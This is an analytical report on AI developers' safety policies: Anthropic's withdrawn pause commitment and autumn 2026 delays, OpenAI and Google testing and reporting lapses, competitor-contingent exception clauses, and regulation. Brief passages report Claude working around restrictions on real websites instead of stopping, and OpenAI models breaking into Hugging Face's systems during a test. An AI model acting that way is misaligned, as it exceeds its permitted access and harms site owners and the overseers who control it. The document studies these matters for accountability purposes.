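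The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter security standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards on a model already in use. That may well be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

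None of the eight updates restored a requirement that an earlier one had removed. But the commitments that Anthropic had weakened by 2026 were mostly promises about future safeguards, and the safeguards it had in use became stronger over the same period. In May 2025 it began using classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to maintain or improve those protections.

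### The withdrawn commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the original policy's central promise, a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

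Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state. From October 2024, a footnote let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists: measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It retained narrower promises to delay development in certain competitive situations.

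Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which safety depends on what all the developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

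Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to do that when American politicians were more interested in competitiveness.

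Some of the planned safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had publicly described the policy as binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, complained that the company was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if a rival had released one first. It also asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic had abandoned.

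Defenders of conditional commitments answered that they had always expected these promises to help mainly by preparing for regulation, and that they had written openly about escape clauses. They also said that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to measures that no longer improve safety. Well before 2026, some sceptics had doubted that the policy strictly required a pause, or that Anthropic would actually pause.

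The policy's wording supports the critics better than remarks by individual employees. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, and in the log for October 2024 it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" while making other rules more flexible. Readers had good reason to rely on that commitment, even if they noticed the footnote.

The collective action argument has some merit, since rivals in Gan's model of three AI companies slowed only partly when one company slowed alone. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which its own pause would let less careful rivals lead AI development, had "not yet arisen". It was therefore withdrawing a promise because of the harm that keeping it might do in future. Announcing this early was more honest than waiting and then breaking the promise, but it also meant that nobody had tested whether a pause would do the harm that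 Anthropic predicted.

### What replaced the commitment

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic has kept to this schedule so far, publishing one report in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

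The company must also maintain a public list of safety goals. These are not "hard commitments", but it promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that could find ways round the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with the outsiders' findings from April to September.

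These measures produce more public information than the old policy did, and the first results are encouraging. But they are a weaker control than the commitment to pause, because a company can publish a candid report about a serious danger without pausing.

### The AI research threshold

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reached one of the thresholds the policy was written to prepare for, the one for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Each generation of such models could help build the next one faster, leaving people too little time to test either.

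The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency behind them. Doubling the rate would fit two years of improvement into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

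In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which had access to confidential data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

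Anthropic changed its position within weeks. On 2 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

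Outsiders can only partly check whether AI developers have restored safeguards. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could see that evidence, so its review is still an outside check, but everyone else has to trust METR's interpretation of it.

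The July update had made the threshold harder to reach. Under the new wording, AI tools could speed up research a great deal without meeting the threshold, if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress steady. Four months later, Anthropic found that even this narrower threshold had been met, so the change can at most have delayed the finding.

Before the February rewrite, version 2.2 had a comparable threshold. Crossing it would have required at least the next level of security, which Anthropic never fully defined, and the company had promised to stop training such models without that security. Under version 3.4, this finding instead leads to research on security, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and reports that outsiders review. The old promise might not have applied yet, because it concerned the abilities of particular models, and Anthropic thought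 no current model had crossed the threshold. But it would probably have applied to the next generation, which Anthropic then delayed.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

In its October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but its first step that autumn was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction was new and restored nothing in the policy, which has no rule on internet access during tests. Its drawback is that offline tests cannot show how a model would behave on the live web.

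The larger steps became public on 30 November, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quoted or described these measures:

| Measure | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model moved from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
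| General release of new frontier models paused | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model delayed | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Newly trained frontier models kept out of research on making AI more capable | 14 days after training |

Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the passage that Rojas quoted concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) also treats the training delay and the postponed launches as separate measures.

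Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make them more reliably behave as intended, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to this work. Existing models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expected these to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". The 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 days or more that he wanted Congress to require.

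These are the company's own accounts. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so they may be able to confirm that a training run did not start in November. They would find it harder to establish when the run would otherwise have started.

### Does a voluntary pause restore the commitment?

The autumn measures restored much of what the old commitment was meant to achieve. Anthropic judged its safeguards inadequate for its next models and held the models back, as it had promised to do in version 2.2. It had never announced a pause under the old policy, so in practice it did more after withdrawing the promise than before.

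But a control is restored only when it is binding as well as in use. Amodei could restart training in January, or earlier, without breaking any rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the measures as first steps towards legislation he was proposing, steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic had not formalized them by early December. Its policy page carries an update dated 2 December 2026, but the newest version listed is still 3.4, in force since July, and the page links to the same file as in mid-November. The update therefore changed none of the policy's commitments.

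Version 3.1 had already stated that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The company rightly called this a clarification, since any developer may stop work on its own product. A commitment to pause makes continuing harder to defend. If Anthropic had continued training in breach of version 2.2, employees could have reported a violation, and outsiders could have pointed to the broken promise. Critics of a voluntary pause that ends too early can only say that they would have judged the risk differently.

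The condition for ending the delay has the same weakness as the one for Northern Ireland's vehicle tests, where exemptions were to last until the minister was "satisfied". Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The condition for releasing new models is a little more specific, because Anthropic could publish how well its classifiers must perform and let an outside evaluator test them.

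In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise partly on the argument that a company that stopped alone might make the world less safe. Nine months later it slowed down alone, hoping that its example would pressure other companies to follow. The two positions are compatible, because six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy might have required, and Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". But the autumn delays show that the company could accept some restraint without a guarantee from its rivals, so it could have promised at least that much in advance.

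For now, the commitment to pause is best counted as not restored, though it could return in a later version of the policy or through a law that applies to every developer.

### Shortened tests and late reports at OpenAI and Google

The best-documented relaxations at OpenAI and Google are changes in practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, implying that testing took less time but not that it was less thorough.

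Publication dates can be checked without relying on anyone's account. In 2023 OpenAI and Google both promised the White House that they would publish safety information on significant new models. Developers usually publish this information in a document called a system card or model card.

| Model | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Same day |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
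| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Same day |

Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said it had tested the model before launch. It published a short report three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the report contained too little information to judge the risks. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promises, which Google denied. OpenAI did not publish a report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, though it later put some test results on a web page.

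Within months, by the end of 2025, both companies were again publishing reports when they released their flagship models. Google went further than before with Gemini 3 Pro and published a separate assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. Both companies resumed prompt reporting before January 2026, when a new California law began requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law should make another lapse less likely, because these developers can no longer justify skipping or delaying a report by pointing to a rival that publishes none.

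The recovery is less impressive if GPT-4 is the wrong comparison, because the companies had published reports promptly only some of the time. The GPT-4o report came almost three months late, a year before the complaints about Google.

It is unknown whether testing time recovered, because OpenAI does not routinely publish how many days its testers have. METR wrote that it had examined o3, a model released in April 2025, in a relatively short time. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR more information, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about how it had been trained. Better access can make up for a shorter test, but it does not show that OpenAI went back to months of testing. Six months may also be the wrong target, because companies now release models much more often, and a new one may differ only slightly from a model that testers already know.

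### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, regularly grades the leading developers. In July 2026, its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

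Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and news reports, together with a questionnaire that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none of them had completed the questionnaire. All the companies did worst on preventing a very capable system from escaping human control.

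The index is good evidence that several companies weakened their published commitments at about the same time, since readers can check the policies themselves. It is weaker evidence about what companies do in practice, because a company that tests carefully but publishes little will get a low grade, and one that writes excellent reports may get a higher grade than its safeguards deserve. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

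The institute is also an advocate that has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its panel included prominent researchers who share that concern, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Reviewers with other views might have given more credit for the new risk reports or considered the old commitments unrealistic from the start, but they would have found it harder to dispute that the promises to pause had changed.

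Anthropic received the index's top grade five months after it withdrew its commitment to pause and five months before Amodei announced the delays. The index ranks companies against each other at one moment, so a company can lead it while relaxing its own rules if the others have promised less. To find out whether a company has restored a safeguard, an evaluator would have to list the company's earlier commitments and check every year which ones it still keeps.

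## Would the exception clauses in AI developers' policies bring safeguards back?

Some AI developers' policies contain a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises stricter conduct if its rivals are careful or far behind. No developer appears to have announced using such a clause, so for now the wording is the best guide to what would happen.

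### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each, it defines a High level of capability, which would make existing threats much worse, and a Critical level, which would create new kinds of threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also while it is developing a Critical one.

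If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

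OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the same conditions but mentions only systems that a rival has released. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk but would now consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released one.

Neither document sets an end date for an adjustment or requires OpenAI to review it. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

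Rivals' conduct also matters when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, because the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. The four conditions do not apply to this decision, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's were weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may shorten or redact it.

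It would also be hard to tell whether the original safeguards had fully returned, because OpenAI treats its list of safeguards as examples, not a checklist. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the responses to Critical capability were not yet specified. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified them. When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet new security controls (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released the model four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by the strength of the new protections rather than by any weakness in other developers' protections.

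### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic lists its commitments about competitors in an appendix to its policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence about competitors | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
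| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

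The first two scenarios became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. It based that finding partly on future models, and the first scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

But neither scenario applies if even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which is probably when competitive pressure is strongest. The requirement that every competitor be careful is hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case, there would be only a 33% chance that all five would do so (0.8⁵).

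If neither scenario applies, but Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must still explain the comparison in its risk report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

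The second scenario could restore much of the commitment to pause that Anthropic withdrew, so it is the closest thing to an exit condition in either company's policy. Under the first scenario, by contrast, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. To be certain, it would need to know about rivals' unreleased models and internal safety work.

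### Google and Meta

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the protections in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It revised the framework that September (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a further set of capability levels in April 2026. If the February statement still applies, it is looser than OpenAI's clause, because it set no conditions the company had to meet before doing less.

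Meta's February 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A rival's release could therefore take Meta's model below that threshold, since people could then do the same harm with the rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by using fixed baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic compares its models with the best AI of 2023 for new weapons of this kind.

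### How the clauses compare with earlier exceptions

The next table applies the seven conditions used to compare the 20 historical cases.

| Condition | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The lower requirements stay | No duty to delay arises |
| Is the end of the pressure observable? | Partly; outsiders can test a rival's released model for misuse, but not its protection against theft | Rarely; much depends on unreleased models |
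| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight from a board committee | The chief executive and the policy's responsible officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust |
| Staff and tools kept? | Not required | Largely, because Anthropic plans to keep testing and monitoring whatever rivals do |
| Organised beneficiaries | Customers who want fewer refusals, researchers who want to move faster, and investors | The same groups |
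| Would harm be visible? | Only if someone could trace an attack to the weaker safeguard | The same for attacks; loss of control over AI research might be harder to see |
| Evidence that the control was unnecessary | Not required | Risk reports must give reasons, but need not test what a stricter safeguard would have prevented |

OpenAI's clause has much in common with India's rules on renegotiated loans, which also had strong beneficiaries and no end date. Anthropic has an advantage that the table does not show, because its regular risk reports must describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in the previous report, even a temporary one. This requirement resembles the quarterly decisions that restored the British bank buffer, although the Bank of England's committee was more independent of the banks than Anthropic's chief executive is of Anthropic.

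### If a rival adds safeguards later

Suppose OpenAI's normal safeguards score 10 on an agreed scale of protection. On 1 March a rival releases a High model with no safeguards, and OpenAI uses its exception clause to lower its own safeguards to 4. On 1 September the rival adds safeguards. OpenAI's obligations then depend on how strong the rival's safeguards are.

| Rival's new score | May OpenAI stay at 4? | What the clause requires |
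|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Nothing |
| 6 | No | A score above 6, but not a return to 10 |
| 10 | No | A return to 10, or a score above 10 if OpenAI still relies on the clause |

OpenAI has to respond in the last two rows because the fourth condition requires it to stay more protective than the rival. But it could argue that the adjustment itself never lapses, because the clause applies once OpenAI confirms that a rival's carelessness "has occurred", and that remains true whatever the rival does afterwards. The clause also sets no date for checking the rival again, so OpenAI might not respond for months.

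If the rival had let people download its model, adding safeguards to later versions would not remove the copies already in use. OpenAI could then reasonably argue that its full safeguards still made little difference.

The clause could also spread relaxation to other companies. A third developer with the same clause could decide that OpenAI, with a score of 4, lacked comparable safeguards, and drop its own score to 5. If each developer judged that its own adjustment added little risk, the others could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

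Under Anthropic's policy, the rival's release in March would rule out the second scenario if the model was highly capable. In September, the scenario would apply if Anthropic had strong evidence that this rival, and every other developer with such a model, could show that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic would then have to either match their protection or delay. A rival's announcement that it had added safeguards would probably not be enough.

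### A clause that ends

OpenAI could write a clause with an expiry date, an exit condition and an outside judge:

1. If an independent evaluator confirms that a rival has released a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce named safeguards in that area. It must first publish their current strength, as measured by the evaluator.
2. A reduction ends after 90 days. OpenAI may renew it twice, each time only if the evaluator finds that the rival still lacks comparable safeguards.
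3. A reduction ends 14 days after the evaluator finds that the rival blocks at least 90% of harmful requests in an agreed test, or has withdrawn the model.
4. During a reduction, OpenAI must keep running the original safeguards and their tests on a random 5% of use, and publish the results monthly.
5. On the day a reduction ends, OpenAI must restore the safeguards to their published strength.

In the same example, suppose the evaluator confirms the rival's release on 15 March. The reduction lasts until 13 June, and one renewal extends it to 11 September. The rival adds safeguards on 1 September, and they pass the evaluator's test a week later, so OpenAI can't renew again and its original safeguards return on 11 September. If the rival had never improved, the second renewal would have run out on 10 December, and OpenAI would then have had to restore its safeguards or openly change its policy.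 A permanent change might be right if the rival's model had made the safeguards pointless, but OpenAI would have to argue for it separately.

The sampling rule has the same purpose as testing a random 2% of cars while a vehicle test is suspended, and it should take little computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring its models during research takes about 20% of the computing power being monitored. At that rate, monitoring a random 5% of use would add about 1% to the computing power used.

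OpenAI has already used an exit condition to end a restriction. During a test in 2026, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused much of its research that let models run code or use the internet, then let each project resume only after deciding it was safe. An outside evaluator could also check such decisions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) says accountability requires an overseer who can see what an organisation does, demand reasons and impose consequences. METR has had much of that visibility at Anthropic, but it cannot block a decision. Under the redrafted clause, the evaluator could end a reduction in safeguards by refusing to support its renewal. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers could serve as a model, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company.

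### What a stricter clause would cost

An evaluator might take weeks to confirm that a rival's safeguards were weak. During that time, OpenAI's restrictions could stop legitimate security researchers from using its model to find flaws, while criminals used the rival's model. The 90% test could also be a poor measure of danger, because determined attackers look for the requests that a safeguard misses. A company might also respond to strict rules by promising less.

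A strict clause could also encourage companies to relax safeguards secretly instead of using the clause. Suppose using the clause costs a company $10 million in delay and scrutiny, and getting caught weakening a safeguard secretly costs it $50 million. Secrecy is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If a stricter clause raises the cost of using it to $20 million, secrecy is cheaper at any chance below 40%.

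Stricter clauses therefore need better detection. Automated trackers can find edits to a published policy. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change to OpenAI's governance framework page within about two days in September 2026, though only links to other pages had changed. Employees are more likely than a tracker to notice a shortened test. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, and California law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

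### Which outside rules could enforce a return?

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could it bring a safeguard back? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Indirectly, by requiring developers to follow and explain their published frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Indirectly, in much the same way |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, if the risk is serious enough |
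| EU code of practice | In use, but signing is voluntary | Indirectly, through records and notice to regulators |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Only if a company's own policy requires it |
| Antitrust protection for safety agreements | Proposed | It could let rivals restore safeguards together |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

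California's SB 53 may not apply to the clauses described above. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this separate document is its framework under the law. OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents. If OpenAI used its rival clause while still meeting its legal framework, it probably would not have to justify the change under SB 53. The law would still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

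OpenAI's legal framework is stricter in one useful respect. Before accepting a model's remaining risks, the company must record why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate those reasons. If OpenAI had relied on a rival's weak safeguards, one obvious condition would be the rival improving them. A regulator could then ask why OpenAI had not restored its own safeguards, although the record would not require it to do so.

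The EU code of practice is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must record how and why they change their frameworks and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model. No other rule in the table would let a public body order a developer to restore a safeguard, though the Commission would need evidence of serious risk and could not act on a broken promise alone.

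On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what they should check. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had met the four conditions in its exception clause, but could not fault it merely for keeping an adjustment for years, because the clause sets no time limit.

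Rivals could avoid waiting for each other by agreeing to restore their safeguards on the same day, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the concerns include exchanges of commercially sensitive information and agreements that limit output. An agreement to hold back models until everyone's safeguards were ready could raise both concerns. Fear of an investigation can discourage even lawful cooperation.

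A clause that one company writes and applies alone avoids most of this risk because it involves no agreement with rivals. Using an independent evaluator would also reduce the risk, since rivals would not have to show each other confidential results. Current law has not prevented some cooperation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models in 2025. Felstead proposed clearer legal protection, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

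AI companies have also called for government action, though neither of the two plans described here is law. Amodei has outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers, backed by governments, so that safety keeps pace with AI's capabilities, and promised specific proposals later.
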